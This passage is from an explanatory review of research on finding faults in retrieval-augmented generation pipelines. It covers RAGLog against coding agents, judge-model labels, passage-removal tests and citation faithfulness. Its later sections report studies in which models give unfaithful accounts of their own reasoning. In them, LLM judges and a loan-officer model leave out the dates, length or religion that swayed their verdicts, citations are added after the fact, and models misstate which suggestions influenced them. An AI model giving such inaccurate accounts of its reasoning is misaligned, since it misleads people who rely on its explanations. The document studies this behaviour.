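### Faults behind correct answers

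Naveed and colleagues took 100 test questions from each of three public collections, DragonBall and two that contain real searches on Google and Bing. They put the 300 questions through five pipelines, which gave 1,500 ordinary runs. At least one stage was faulty in 551 runs. Of those, 202 still ended in a correct answer, as in the GDPR example, so a team that checked only the answers would have missed them.

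Some of these hidden faults are probably trivial, such as harmless elaborations by the generator. The researchers corrected 19 labels in the training runs, which affected about 2% of those runs. At the same rate, around 28 test runs would also lose a label.

Of the 357 wrong answers, 252 (71%) came from runs with a fault before the generator. Naveed and colleagues describe these answers as "caused by" the earlier stage, but their evidence doesn't establish that. They counted runs where the fault was present but didn't repair the faulty stage and rerun the pipeline to see whether the answer changed. A fault can be present and do no harm, as the 202 correct answers show. A run that gave a wrong answer may also have had a fault in the generator.

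The counts limit how common the second problem can be. The 551 faulty runs contained 670 faults, so at most 119 runs had more than one. The judges therefore found nothing wrong with the generator in at least 133 of the 252 cases, and the earlier stage is the most likely cause in those.

The faults the researchers planted provide better evidence about cause. The researchers damaged one stage at a time, using only questions that the same pipeline had handled without a fault. The table covers the runs in which the judges confirmed a fault at the damaged stage.

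| Damaged stage | Confirmed faults | Wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Retriever | 50 | 49 (98%) |
| Reranker | 29 | 26 (90%) |
| Generator | 33 | 17 (52%) |
| Rewriter | 60 | 17 (28%) |
| Embedder | 150 | 19 (13%) |

A confirmed retriever fault nearly always led to a wrong answer, but an embedder fault seldom did. In 74 runs, the researchers misspelled the key name in the text sent to the embedder, and only three of the answers were wrong. The judges could see the final answer and may have been more willing to confirm a fault when that answer was wrong, so the top two percentages may be a little high. But most of the ordinary faults before the generator were in the retriever or the reranker, so the word "caused" is probably right for most of the 252 answers. The word is much harder to justify for a run whose only known fault is an awkward rewrite.

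### RAGLog and two coding agents

A developer without a special tool might hand the logs to a coding agent, a language model that can write and run its own programs. Naveed and colleagues therefore gave the same logs to Claude Code, running on the same Haiku model as RAGLog, and to Codex, running on the stronger GPT-5.5. They also gave the agents definitions of each stage and of what counts as a fault.

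The main measure is pooled F1. Each stage of each run counts as one decision, faulty or not, and the 1,500 ordinary runs contain 6,000 such decisions. Pooled F1 combines them all:

F1 = 2 × hits / (2 × hits + false alarms + misses)

The counts below are approximate because they are worked out from the published percentages.

| | Faults found, of 670 | False alarms | Pooled F1, ordinary runs | Pooled F1, planted faults |
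|---|---|---|---|---|
| RAGLog | 525 | 245 | 0.73 | 0.84 |
| Claude Code | 305 | 75 | 0.58 | 0.80 |
| Codex | 265 | 85 | 0.52 | 0.82 |

A crude method can get a high pooled F1. On Aegis, a benchmark for identifying which agents in a team were at fault, Xu and Gao found that blaming every agent scored 49%, almost as high as GPT-4.1's 50%. This isn't a problem on RAGLog's ordinary runs, where flagging every stage would score only 20%.

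RAGLog leads on ordinary runs because it finds far more of the faults. It found about 220 more than Claude Code, but also raised about 170 more false alarms. The next table shows the share of faults each tool found at each stage.

| Stage | Ordinary faults | RAGLog | Claude Code | Codex | Faults in the planted set | RAGLog | Claude Code | Codex |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rewriter | 42 | 76% | 21% | 2% | 77 | 87% | 79% | 82% |
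| Embedder | 10 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 159 | 91% | 89% | 94% |
| Retriever | 227 | 87% | 65% | 69% | 67 | 82% | 42% | 66% |
| Reranker | 62 | 77% | 50% | 42% | 36 | 94% | 67% | 61% |
| Generator | 329 | 75% | 36% | 25% | 80 | 75% | 41% | 38% |

The agents missed most of the ordinary generator faults. Finding one usually means comparing each statement in the answer with the chunks, which RAGLog does for every run. The agents also missed most of the hidden faults. In the 202 runs with correct answers, RAGLog correctly flagged a faulty stage in 144 (71%), Claude Code in 59 (29%) and Codex in 32 (16%). Both agents did better when the answer was wrong. Claude Code correctly flagged a faulty stage in 63% of those faulty runs and Codex in 58%, compared with 85% for RAGLog, so the agents may have been looking mainly for visible failures.

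Developers usually want to know where to look first. In runs with a wrong answer and at least one fault, the earliest stage that RAGLog flagged was the earliest faulty one 78% of the time, compared with 59% for Claude Code and 55% for Codex.

RAGLog's flags still need checking. When it flagged the rewriter, it was right only 42% of the time, and it flagged at least one stage in 13.6% of the fault-free runs, compared with 5.4% for Claude Code and 4.0% for Codex. More than a third of the test runs had a fault. If only one in ten had a fault and RAGLog's error rates stayed the same, about 60% of the runs it flagged would be fault-free.

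The comparison also gave RAGLog some advantages. Its classifiers had learned from 1,000 labelled runs, while the agents saw no examples and so had less chance to learn which additions the judges considered harmless and which they counted as faults. The agents also had to examine 50 ordinary runs at a time, whereas RAGLog analyzed each run separately. An agent that received a few labelled examples and one run at a time might do better.

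Naveed and colleagues tested whether the logs' messy format was lowering the agents' scores. In a pilot with 291 runs, they gave the agents the same tidy records that RAGLog uses. Claude Code's F1 rose from 0.72 to 0.77, Codex's fell from 0.77 to 0.75, and RAGLog's was 0.81. Even with these records, Claude Code found only 15% of the generator faults and Codex 36%, compared with 74% for RAGLog. Most of the difference therefore seems to come from the checks and the training.

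### Which parts of RAGLog matter

Removing the language model's checks lowered pooled F1 on ordinary runs from 0.73 to 0.45. Removing any other group of checks had a much smaller effect on those runs. The evidence-flow check was the only individual check whose removal made a statistically significant difference on both ordinary and planted faults, but the drops were small (0.027 and 0.025). Limiting each classifier to measurements from its own stage lowered F1 by 0.012 on ordinary runs, which could be due to chance.

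The embedding checks made almost no difference on ordinary runs (0.005) but a large difference on planted faults (0.111). A query cut in half is easy to spot by comparing it with the question, but such faults seldom occur in ordinary runs. A team that tuned its diagnoser only on planted faults could therefore prioritize the wrong checks.

RAGLog also does worse on pipelines it hasn't seen. When Naveed and colleagues trained it on four pipelines and tested it on the fifth, its F1 on ordinary runs averaged 0.67 with Haiku, 0.61 with GPT-5 Mini and 0.60 with Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. All three scores are still higher than those of both agents, but the lower two are only slightly above Claude Code's.

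### Why the agents catch up on planted faults

The three tools score almost the same on planted faults, mainly because the planted set has a different mix of faults from ordinary runs. Rewriter and embedder faults make up 56% of planted faults but only 8% of those in ordinary runs. They are easy to see when planted, and all three tools found most of them.

Xu and Gao recommend recalculating a benchmark's scores with other mixes of cases to see whether the ranking changes. The published figures are sufficient to do this here. If each tool kept its hit and false-alarm rates from the planted set, but faults occurred at each stage as often as in ordinary runs, pooled F1 would be about 0.73 for RAGLog, 0.61 for Claude Code and 0.65 for Codex. RAGLog's score would equal its actual score on ordinary runs, and Claude Code's would be close to its actual 0.58. Only Codex would still score clearly higher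 on planted faults than on ordinary ones.

The choice of damaged runs also affects the scores. Naveed and colleagues picked 480 of the 634 damaged runs for the test, favoring those in which the judges had confirmed a fault. This raised the confirmed share from 54% to 67% (322 runs). RAGLog flagged the damaged stage in 90% of those 322 runs, Codex in 87% and Claude Code in 80%.

These percentages cover only damage that the judges could recognize. If the other 158 runs all contained real faults that RAGLog missed, its detection rate would be about 60%. The true rate is probably much closer to 90%, because a lot of the tampering did no harm. In 150 runs, for example, the researchers surrounded the key passage with passages about similar entities, and the judges confirmed a generator fault in only 33. Leaving harmless tampering out of the count makes sense, but it means that the judges' errors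 affect which faults the tools have to find, and a fault that the judges overlooked counts against any tool that finds it.

### Labels from language models

The judges, GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 5.5, had the reference answer, which made their task much easier than RAGLog's. They listed what they found at each stage, and fixed rules turned the findings into labels. When the two disagreed, Claude Opus 5.5 decided.

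A single model settled the disputed labels in 367 of the 1,500 ordinary runs (24%) and 181 of the 480 planted ones (38%). Those 367 runs had at least one disputed label each, and the final labels contain only 670 faults, so the number of faults, and every score based on it, depends heavily on that model's rulings.

Naveed and colleagues plan to have people label a sample of the runs, but for now RAGLog's F1 of 0.73 measures how well it predicts the verdicts of judge models that were given the correct answer. Faults that both the judges and RAGLog's checks miss don't lower the score. RAGLog also learned from the same judges' labels, so it may have picked up some of their biases.

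The judges might favor models from their own company, but this is a smaller worry. RAGLog and Claude Code both ran on Haiku, so such a bias would presumably have helped both. RAGLog also beat the two agents with Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite (0.67), and none of the judges came from Google.

RAGLog's own verdicts seem to vary little by chance. The researchers applied its language-model checks three times to 150 runs, and 95–97% of the stage verdicts stayed the same. They didn't repeat the agents' runs.

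### Evidence from other applications

*TRAIL* (Deshpande, Gangal and colleagues, 2025) introduced a collection of 148 logs from AI agents that do research or write code, with faults labelled by people. The best model it tested scored only 11%. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) tested a GPT-4o judge on 143 of these logs, and the judge never named the exact faulty step. Always guessing the middle step was right 10% of the time on the research tasks and 3% on the coding tasks. But GPT-4o is an old model, and it received only each step's name, status and attributes.

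Newer models do much better, especially when they check a log in small pieces, as RAGLog does. *Holistic Evaluation and Failure Diagnosis of AI Agents* (Madvil, Dym and colleagues, 2026) used GPT-5.4 to judge each step separately, then added checks of the whole run for problems such as repeated searches. *Evidence-First Agentic Verification* (Sanayei, Dumitru and colleagues, 2026) tested SAURON, a system in which one model looks up short parts of the log and makes claims about them. A mechanical comparison checks exact values, and another model checks claims that need interpretation. SAURON accepts a verdict only if verified claims support it.

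| Model | Method | Research tasks | Coding tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | Whole log at once | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.4 | Step by step (Madvil and colleagues) | 82% | 86% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Whole log at once | 55% | 21% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | SAURON (Sanayei and colleagues) | 73% | 43% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | Whole log at once | 48% | 17% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | SAURON (Sanayei and colleagues) | 77% | 57% |

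The GPT-5.4 scores aren't comparable with the others, because Madvil and colleagues measure the share of flagged steps that were really faulty, while Sanayei and colleagues measure the share of faulty steps that the system found. Within each pair, though, both methods use the same model, and the piecemeal one scores clearly higher. The gain for GPT-5.4 may be somewhat overstated, because Madvil and colleagues work for Deepchecks, which sells evaluation software, and they used another model to translate their system's output into TRAIL's categories. The piecemeal method also costs more, with SAURON costing two to three times as much as a single reading of the log.

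Naming the type of error as well as its location is much harder. With GPT-5.6 Sol, SAURON got both right for 44% of the errors in the research tasks and 10% in the coding tasks. In a different set of tasks, it detected 97% of planted faults and raised false alarms in 2% of the undamaged runs. The two results measure somewhat different skills, since detecting a fault is easier than locating it, but a team that saw only the 97% would expect far too much of SAURON.

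Human labels can also be inconsistent. Madvil and colleagues found a log in TRAIL where an agent repeatedly called a tool with badly formed input. The annotators twice attributed the mistake to the tool's step, then attributed the same mistake to the step where the model wrote the input. A diagnoser that always attributed it to the model's step would be consistent and arguably right, but it would lose marks for disagreeing with the first two labels.

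Finding faults from logs doesn't always require a language model. In *LLMRCA*, Tan, He and colleagues trained a neural network on normal requests to a RAG application, using its logs, traces and measurements such as processor load. The network tries to reconstruct each new request, and the method flags the parts it reconstructs badly as possible causes. For problems with answer quality, the top-ranked cause was correct 92.86% of the time. That result comes from one application and one type of request. The method also looks for unusual behavior, so if a retriever regularly missed the same policy, the network would have learned to treat the miss as normal.

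## Can a model explain why the generator departed from its evidence?

RAGLog and claim-by-claim checking can show that the generator departed from its evidence, but not why. The right repair depends on the reason. For example, better reranking helps if irrelevant passages distracted the generator, but not if the generator misread the right passage.

### One wrong answer, four possible causes

Suppose a new part-time employee asks how much parental leave they get, and the chatbot answers "90 days". The trace shows two passages, one from the leave policy, which gives full-time employees 60 days of parental leave, rising to 90 after two years. The other passage allows up to 90 days of sick leave.

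| Possible cause | What happened | Test | Result that points to this cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory | The generator had learned in training that 90 days is typical | Ask again without any passages | The answer is still 90 |
| Distraction | It took the figure from the sick-leave passage | Change that passage's 90 to 85 | The answer becomes 85 |
| Misreading | It gave a new employee the two-year figure | Change the leave policy's 90 to 80 | The answer becomes 80 |
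| Failure to decline | It answered although the policy doesn't cover part-time staff | Ask other questions that the documents can't answer | It answers those too |

A careful reader of the trace can see that the generator should have declined to answer, but not where it got the 90, because memory, distraction and misreading would all leave the same record. A diagnoser that reads only the trace can identify which cause is most common in general, but it can't determine which one produced this answer.

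Distraction is common in small models. In *Can Small Language Models Use What They Retrieve?* (2026), Llama-3.1-8B answered 24.0% of questions correctly without passages and 16.5–17.5% with them. Adding a passage made models of up to 3 billion parameters lose answers they already knew, about as often with the right passage as with noise. Telling one of these models to ignore unhelpful passages made almost no difference. *EpiQAL* (2026), a test on epidemiology articles, found that a randomly chosen article led to worse results than no article.

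### How much did a passage contribute?

Guo (2026), in *The Deterministic Horizon*, a doctoral thesis, defines the effect of a passage *d* on a claim *c* as:

Effect = P(*c* | *d* present) − P(*c* | *d* removed)

Suppose the generator cites a passage for a claim, then answers the same question 20 times with the passage and 20 times without it. If the claim appears in 18 answers with the passage and 17 without, the effect is 0.90 − 0.85 = 0.05, so the claim depended little on the passage. If it appears in only 3 answers without the passage, the effect is 0.90 − 0.15 = 0.75, so the claim depended heavily on it.

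Guo counts a passage as a cause if its effect is above 0.15. Twenty samples are too few to tell whether a passage that scores 0.05 passes this threshold, because its true effect could easily be anywhere from about −0.15 to 0.25. Narrowing that range to 0.05 on either side of the score would take more than 300 samples with the passage and as many without it. Guo avoids this problem by measuring how the model's internal scores for the claim's words change, but developers who use a closed model may not have access to those scores.

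The same formula can trace an error to a passage. If the generator writes "90 days" much less often when the sick-leave passage is removed, that passage probably supplied the figure. Changing the number in that passage is a more specific test than removing it, because removal also shortens the prompt and moves the other passages.

A control can show whether removing a passage lowers accuracy regardless of its content. *Does the Selected Object Reach the Reader?* (2026) used 64 questions whose answers had depended on one passage in earlier tests. Removing that passage lowered the share of exactly correct answers by 77.6 percentage points. For 59 of the questions, the researchers ran a separate test in which they removed a different passage of similar length, and accuracy was 81.4 points higher than when they removed the important one. The effects are large partly because the researchers chose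 questions that had already shown this dependence, but the control rules out the shorter prompt as the explanation.

### Removing, replacing and duplicating passages

In *CUE-R*, Jain and Vedam (2026) tested passages by removing one of the five retrieved, replacing it with a related passage that didn't support the answer, or duplicating it. Where possible, they chose a passage that the model reported using and that the benchmark marked as evidence. The questions usually required facts from more than one passage. The table shows the share of correct answers.

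| Model and questions | Unchanged | Removed | Replaced | Duplicated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3 8B, 200 from HotpotQA | 58.5% | 28.5% | 27.0% | 58.5% |
| Qwen-3 8B, 100 from 2WikiMultihopQA | 54% | 39% | 37% | 51% |
| GPT-5.2, 100 from HotpotQA | 69% | 48% | 49% | 67% |

Qwen's accuracy on HotpotQA fell from 58% to 22% when it received no passages. Removing one well-chosen passage therefore lowered accuracy about four-fifths as much as removing all five.

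Replacing the evidence was hardly worse than removing it, so most of the harm came from losing the evidence rather than from the new passage. In another test of about 99 questions, accuracy was 35.4% whether the replacement was random or closely resembled the original. Every prompt in *CUE-R* already contained other passages, so one more distractor may have had little effect, which could explain why these results seem to conflict with the evidence that passages distract small models.

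GPT-5.2 still answered 48% of questions correctly after a passage that it had usually reported using was removed. It may have learned some of the answers in training, found them in other passages or guessed. Jain and Vedam didn't test GPT-5.2 without any passages, so their results don't separate these possibilities.

### When removal tests miss a cause

A removal test can miss a passage's influence if another passage contains the same information. Jain and Vedam took 51 questions for which the retriever had found at least two supporting passages. Answer quality (F1) fell by 0.205 when they removed one passage, by 0.186 when they removed the other, and by 0.493 when they removed both. In seven of the 51 cases, removing either passage alone didn't change the answer, but removing both made it wrong.

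*RAGE Against the Machine* (Rorseth, Godfrey and colleagues, 2024) describes an early tool, RAGE, that removes larger and larger sets of passages until the answer changes. Ten passages have 1,023 possible combinations, so RAGE first tries those that look most relevant. It also tests the order of the passages. When Llama 2 had to choose the best of three tennis players, it named Roger Federer, who led the ranking in the first document. Moving that document to second place changed the answer to Novak Djokovic. A removal test would have shown that the document affected the answer, but not that its position did.

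Memory is harder to deal with because a developer can't remove it from the prompt. *Language Models Make New Research Sound Old* (2026) found that replacing a closely related paper reduced models' hedging about new findings by 47 points when the model didn't remember the paper, but by only 14 points when it did. More capable models remembered more of the papers, so removal tests may become less informative as models improve.

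*Jevidence* (2026) presents a model trained to predict the results of removal tests. Its predictions agree with the evidence people mark more closely than the actual test results do, especially when the evidence is redundant or the generator doesn't need it. The model is therefore useful for finding where a document supports an answer, but not necessarily what the generator used. If the generator could answer without the document, a removal effect of zero may be correct, even though people can point to a supporting sentence.

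### Did models add 57% of citations after the fact?

The experiment by Wallat and colleagues supports only part of a widely repeated description of its result, that up to 57% of citations are added after the fact to answers the model would have given anyway. Guo's thesis describes the result in much this way.

Wallat and colleagues tested Command R+, a 104-billion-parameter model that Cohere built for RAG, on Natural Questions, a collection of real user questions that can be answered from Wikipedia. The model received five passages and wrote an answer with citations. The researchers then copied a short cited phrase from the answer, such as "Emperor penguin", to the end of another passage and ran the model again to see whether it now cited the altered passage for that phrase.

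The model cited the altered passage in 57% of cases when the passage was relevant but previously uncited, in 55% when the first answer had cited it for something else, and in 12% when it was random. A model that cites a passage because of a bare phrase seems to be matching words rather than recording where it got the information. But Wallat and colleagues didn't remove the original source, so they didn't test whether the model would have given the same answer without it. The 57% measures how often citations could be drawn to an altered passage in the most favorable of the three conditions, not how often ordinary citations are unfaithful.

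Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, repeated the experiment with a much smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B, and added a control without the planted words. The effect of planting is:

Planting effect = P(cites the passage | words planted) − P(cites the passage | no words planted)

For relevant but uncited passages, the effect was 14.0% on Natural Questions, 9.1% and 14.8% on two other Wikipedia-based sets, and 2.9% on RAGTruth. In one case, the model correctly answered that Heath Ledger played the Joker in *The Dark Knight* and cited an article about him. After the researchers added four words of that answer to a summary of a Batman cartoon, the model cited the summary instead.

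Part of the difference from 57% comes from how the two studies counted reruns. Wallat and colleagues counted only those in which the phrase reappeared, whereas Khan and Bhuyan counted all of them. Applying the same filter would probably raise Khan and Bhuyan's rates to 25% at most, so the choice of model, prompt or phrase must matter too.

The interpretation is also uncertain. Khan and Bhuyan point out that the planted words are in the altered passage, so the model may be following the instruction to answer from the passages. Their experiment shows that citations can move easily, but not what produced the answer.

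Khan and Bhuyan also tested three versions of the model that other researchers had trained to search, with rewards for correct answers. None cited more faithfully than the original, and one did slightly worse on RAGTruth. This isn't surprising, since the training didn't reward the choice of citation.

Faizan and Alharthi (2026), in *ProvenAI*, combined citation checks with removal tests. In one worked example, the citations matched the marked evidence, but one cited source had little influence and seven uncited sources appeared to change the output. Those seven are weaker evidence than they seem because the method compares each passage with the median for that question, so it labels about half of the passages influential however small their effects are. Faizan and Alharthi didn't run the removal tests on their full set of 7,405 questions because each question would have needed about eleven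 runs.

### Looking inside the generator

Researchers can also examine a model's internal activity, if they have access to it. In *How Do LLMs Cite?*, van Dort and Heuss (2026) gave Llama-3.1-8B the same question twice, once with a supporting document and once with an irrelevant one. They then swapped parts of the internal activity between the two runs and measured whether the model became more or less likely to add a citation.

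The decision to cite depended heavily on whether a name in the question also appeared in the document. The internal activity at the answer was not among the strongest influences. The model therefore seems to choose citations partly independently of the answer, which would explain why citations can change while answers stay the same. The experiments mainly used simple questions about single facts, such as the capital of Uganda, so the process may differ in longer answers.

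*Why Retrieval-Augmented Generation Fails* (Guo, Lin and colleagues, May 2026) uses attribution graphs to compare right and wrong answers from Llama-3 8B, with 500 of each for each of three sets of multi-step questions. These graphs map how strongly each word in the prompt and answer influences other words as information passes through the model's layers.

When the model answered wrongly, a few words had most of the influence, and information took shorter, more fragmented paths through the model than when it answered correctly. On 667 questions with both useful and distracting passages, the model relied more on text that superficially matched the question when it answered wrongly. Guo and colleagues conclude that it began using the passages before it had properly processed the question.

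A classifier trained on these graphs recognized wrong answers better than Llama did when asked to judge its own answers, by an average of 11.53% in accuracy. The graphs are therefore useful for detecting errors, but the comparison doesn't show what caused the errors, because hard questions might produce both fragmented graphs and wrong answers.

Guo and colleagues therefore changed the process by strengthening the model's attention to the question and weakening its early attention to the passages. Accuracy on the 667 questions rose from 56.5% to 61.6%, or about 34 more correct answers. This is some evidence that early reliance on the passages causes errors. However, the researchers had found the pattern on the same questions and didn't compare the change with other adjustments of similar size. Most of the wrong answers also remained wrong.

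### Questions that the documents can't answer

Testing whether a RAG system declines to answer when it should requires questions whose answers are missing from the documents. *Why RAGs Hallucinate* (Do Rosario, Younes and Pires, 2026) tested three commercial RAG products this way in August 2026. All three researchers are affiliated with CustomGPT.ai, which makes one of the products.

The researchers collected a web page for each of 1,000 factual questions and gave all the pages to each product. For 18 questions, the page turned out not to contain the answer. They asked each of these questions three times and counted any answer as a violation, even if it was correct.

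| Product | Answers to unanswerable questions, of 54 | Violation rate | Correct by the reference answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| CustomGPT.ai | 9 | 16.7% | 6 |
| OpenAI | 12 | 22.2% | 6 |
| Gemini | 53 | 98.1% | 33 |

CustomGPT.ai and OpenAI differ by one question, which means little. Gemini's rate is clearly higher, even with only 18 questions. The products were right on 97–98% of the questions they answered out of the 1,000, so an ordinary accuracy test would not have shown this difference.

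The products weren't tested under entirely equal conditions. The researchers instructed OpenAI's and Gemini's products to decline when the documents lacked an answer but didn't instruct CustomGPT.ai's to do so, which should have put it at a disadvantage. Gemini ran on a lighter model with minimal reasoning, so its result may not apply to Google's stronger models.

According to do Rosario and colleagues, the answers came from the models' memory. This is likely for the correct ones, since the documents didn't contain them. Gemini's 20 wrong answers could also have come from loosely related passages. The test shows that a product answers when it should decline, but a developer would still need to remove or edit passages to find out where a wrong answer came from.

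A system can also be quite good at declining to answer when the evidence is missing. *MuninAI* (2026) describes a research assistant tested on 50 questions that each depended on a single paper. After the researchers removed those papers, three open models declined 80–89% of the questions they had previously answered correctly.

### Do generators know what they used?

Asking the generator which information it relied on would take much less work than running these tests. *Did the Model Use That?* (Zhou, Sang and colleagues, 2026) compared such statements with removal tests. Each model ended its answer with a line naming the information it had relied on, or "none". The researchers then asked the question four more times without that information. If the model's original answer was the suggested one, they counted the information as influential when at most one of the four new answers matched it,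 and as not influential when at least three did.

Eleven leading models were tested with suggestions from users, such as a proposed answer to a trivia question. Their balanced accuracy in reporting whether a suggestion had influenced them ranged from 0.50, which is chance, to 0.66. Nine models acknowledged only 1–31% of the influential suggestions. The other two, GPT-5 mini and GPT-5.5, acknowledged more, but they also reported being influenced by many suggestions that had made no difference. GPT-5 mini reported being influenced by 71% of the influential suggestions and 65% of the others, while the figures for GPT-5.5 were 55% and 23%. An acknowledgment from GPT-5 mini was therefore weak evidence that the suggestion had mattered.

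Training can make a model's statements about what influenced it more accurate. Zhou and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on examples in which the final line matched the result of the removal test. Its balanced accuracy on user suggestions rose from 0.49 to 0.86, but across suggestions, passages and other kinds of information, it was still wrong about one time in six. Training on user suggestions alone made statements about other kinds of information less accurate, so the leading models' results for suggestions may not carry over to retrieved passages. Training a model to admit an influence in its reasoning didn't work as well, because the model seldom repeated the admission in its final answer.

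No study has yet directly compared leading models' statements about retrieved passages with removal tests on those passages. Researchers also haven't checked whether a generator can correctly report that it misread a policy or took a number from the wrong passage. Jain and Vedam came close by asking models which passages they had used and then usually removing one of those. But they didn't report whether removing a passage the model had named did more harm than removing one it hadn't.

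## Does the written explanation show how the verdict was reached?

A diagnoser's explanation describes what went wrong in the pipeline. Developers may also read it as an account of how the diagnoser reached its verdict, but it can be right about the failure and wrong about the diagnoser's reasoning, or vice versa.

Suppose a chatbot replies that it can't find the number of days of parental leave, and the retriever did miss the leave policy. A diagnoser blames the retriever and explains that no retrieved chunk states the number. Both the verdict and the statement about the chunks are correct. But perhaps this diagnoser blames the retriever whenever a chatbot says it can't find something. In that case the chunks played no part in the verdict, and the explanation misstates how the diagnoser reached it. The developer wouldn't find out until a run like Alex's, where the chatbot gave the same reply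 although the generator had received the right chunk.

RAGEC can produce the opposite mismatch, a wrong verdict with an accurate explanation of how it was reached. It can attribute an omission to the generator even when the generator never received the missing fact, as long as more than half of the evidence reached it. A printout of that rule and the chunk count would show exactly how RAGEC reached its verdict, so a developer could see why the verdict was wrong and change the rule.

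### Changing one thing at a time

*Walk the Talk?* (Matton, Ness and colleagues, 2025) measures faithfulness by changing one "concept" in a question, such as a person's age, and checking how much the model's answers change. It then compares that change with how often the model's explanations cite the concept.

In their opening example, they asked GPT-3.5 100 times which of two applicants was better qualified to be a nurse. It chose the woman 74% of the time. When they swapped the applicants' genders and changed nothing else, it chose the other applicant, now the woman, 70% of the time. Its explanations often cited skills and age but never gender.

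The effect of a concept is the average, over all altered versions of the question, of

Σ P(answer | altered) × ln [P(answer | altered) / P(answer | original)]

where the sum runs over the possible answers. This is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero if the change makes no difference and grows as the two sets of probabilities move apart. For the nurse question, with the swap as the only altered version, gender's effect is 0.70 × ln(0.70/0.26) + 0.30 × ln(0.30/0.74), or about 0.42. Its citation rate is 0.

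Faithfulness is the correlation, across all the concepts in a question, between a concept's effect and how often the explanations cite it. A score near 1 means the explanations cite concepts roughly in proportion to their effects. A negative score means they tend to cite concepts with smaller effects more often.

In the full method, GPT-4o lists the concepts in a question and rewrites the question with one of them changed or removed. The model under test answers each version 50 times, and GPT-4o notes which concepts each explanation gives as reasons. Because 50 answers give a noisy estimate, a statistical model pools the results for similar concepts.

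One medical question describes a 19-year-old who collapsed at cheerleading practice, insists that she is fat and refuses hospital meals. It asks for the best long-term treatment. These are the results for three of the concepts with Claude 3.5 Sonnet:

| Concept | Effect on the answer | Share of explanations citing it |
|---|---|---|
| Mental status on arrival | 0.32 | 0% |
| Refusal of further treatment | 0.10 | 96% |
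| Vital signs on arrival | 0.07 | 100% |

A doctor who read only the explanations would misunderstand what the answer depended on. The score for this question was −0.27, though the 90% interval ran from −0.75 to 0.22.

Matton and colleagues used 30 questions from a test of social bias and 30 from medical licensing exams. The table gives the overall scores, with 90% intervals in brackets.

| Model | Social bias | Medicine |
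|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.75 (0.42–1.00) | 0.50 (0.18–0.77) |
| GPT-4o | 0.56 (0.24–0.86) | 0.34 (0.05–0.65) |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.62 (0.28–0.91) | 0.30 (0.01–0.59) |

The intervals overlap too much to show that GPT-3.5, the oldest of the three, explains itself best. It is also hard to tell from a single score what the explanations leave out. GPT-3.5 more often left out the influence of social bias. GPT-4o more often declined to choose between two people and cited only the question's ambiguity, though the mention of their social identity had also made it decline.

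Like removing one passage at a time, the method can miss an influence when two concepts carry the same information.

The method should transfer to a diagnoser. The concepts would be parts of the trace, such as the chunk containing the answer or the wording of the chatbot's reply, and the diagnoser's answer would be the stage it blames. Testing one run with five concepts would take 300 diagnoses (six versions, 50 times each), so a developer would do this for a sample of runs rather than every failure.

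### What judges leave out of their reasons

Several newer experiments apply a simpler version of this test to LLM judges. In *The Silent Judge*, Marioriyad, Rohban and Soleymani Baghshah (2025) had GPT-4o choose between two answers to each of 100 factual questions. When labels dated the first answer to 2025 and the second to 1950, GPT-4o chose the first answer 72 times. When the researchers swapped the labels, it chose the first answer only 42 times. Its explanations never mentioned the dates and instead cited qualities such as clarity and completeness.

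*The Judge Who Never Admits* (Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues, 2026) extended the experiment to six judges. On the factual questions, four of them never mentioned the date in their reasons. The date appeared in 46% of Gemma 3 27B's reasons and 57% of Qwen3-235B's, yet swapping the dates still moved their choices by 37 and 32 percentage points. On short stories, swapping the dates moved these two judges' choices almost as much, but the date appeared in 0% and 5% of their reasons. Claude 3 Haiku, which never mentioned the date, had the largest shift, 71 points on the stories.

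Preferring the newer answer is sometimes correct. A judge comparing two leave policies, for example, should choose the current one. Its explanations also needn't mention the date when the date didn't decide the verdict. But if the date changes 30% of the verdicts, roughly 30% of the explanations should mention it, and most of these judges never mentioned it.

A judge model can favor a text for its length and then present that length as a merit in its explanation. In *Faithful or Fabricated?*, Tapwal, Kumar and Maple (2026) padded one summary in each pair with redundant text and had five small open models compare the two. The padding moved the models' choices toward the longer summary by 4–11 points. In 30–55% of the explanations, the wording also matched the padding, for instance by treating length as "detail". A more confident tone had a similar effect. When the models had to consider accuracy,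 completeness, conciseness and fluency before choosing, padding moved their choices even more, by 9–14 points. These figures are rough because Tapwal and colleagues scored the wording automatically, without human checks, and report no confidence intervals.

Judges can also be influenced by the order of the answers and by whether they wrote one of them. *MM-JudgeBias* (2026) tested models that judge both text and images. Many changed their preference when the order of two answers changed, length swayed them even more than order, and they tended to score their own answers higher. *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias* (2026) points out that a model may also prefer its own text because that text is better. Marioriyad and colleagues labelled answers as the work of a human, a language model or an unknown source. The judges tended to favour answers labelled as human, followed by those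 labelled as a model's and then those of unknown source, but they almost never mentioned the labels. The researchers didn't test whether judges mention the influence of answer order or of a preference for their own writing.

All of these could affect a diagnoser, which chooses from a list of stages and may come from the same company as the generator. A developer can reverse the list and see whether the verdict changes, or repeat the diagnosis with another company's model. RAGVue reports agreement among judges, but this wouldn't reveal a preference they all share.

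These checks only work for influences that someone has thought of. Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026), in *Biases in the Blind Spot*, automated the search for others. A language model reads 30 sample cases and suggests features that might affect decisions. Software then creates pairs of cases that differ in one feature and tests whether decisions shift in one direction more than chance would explain. It discards a feature if the model making the decisions cites it as a reason in more than 30% of the decisions that changed.

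With Claude Sonnet 4 as a loan officer, the search found that applicants from minority religions were 3.7 points more likely to get a loan. Religion appeared in Claude's explanation in only 12.4% of the cases where it had changed the decision. Two applications were identical except for a sentence about religion, and Claude rejected one and approved the other. The explanation for the rejection was the applicant's debts relative to income, while the explanation for the approval was that good credit outweighed the same debts. Each explanation looks reasonable alone, so the problem is visible only when the two are compared. Most of the effects were small, at 3–5 points in the hiring tests. The same search could run on any diagnoser, since it needs only inputs and outputs.

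### When the verdict and the text come from different parts

In some diagnostic tools, the part that writes the explanation isn't the part that decides.

| Tool | What chooses the stage | What the developer reads |
|---|---|---|
| RAGLog | Trained classifiers | Text from the language model's checks, which supply some of the classifiers' measurements |
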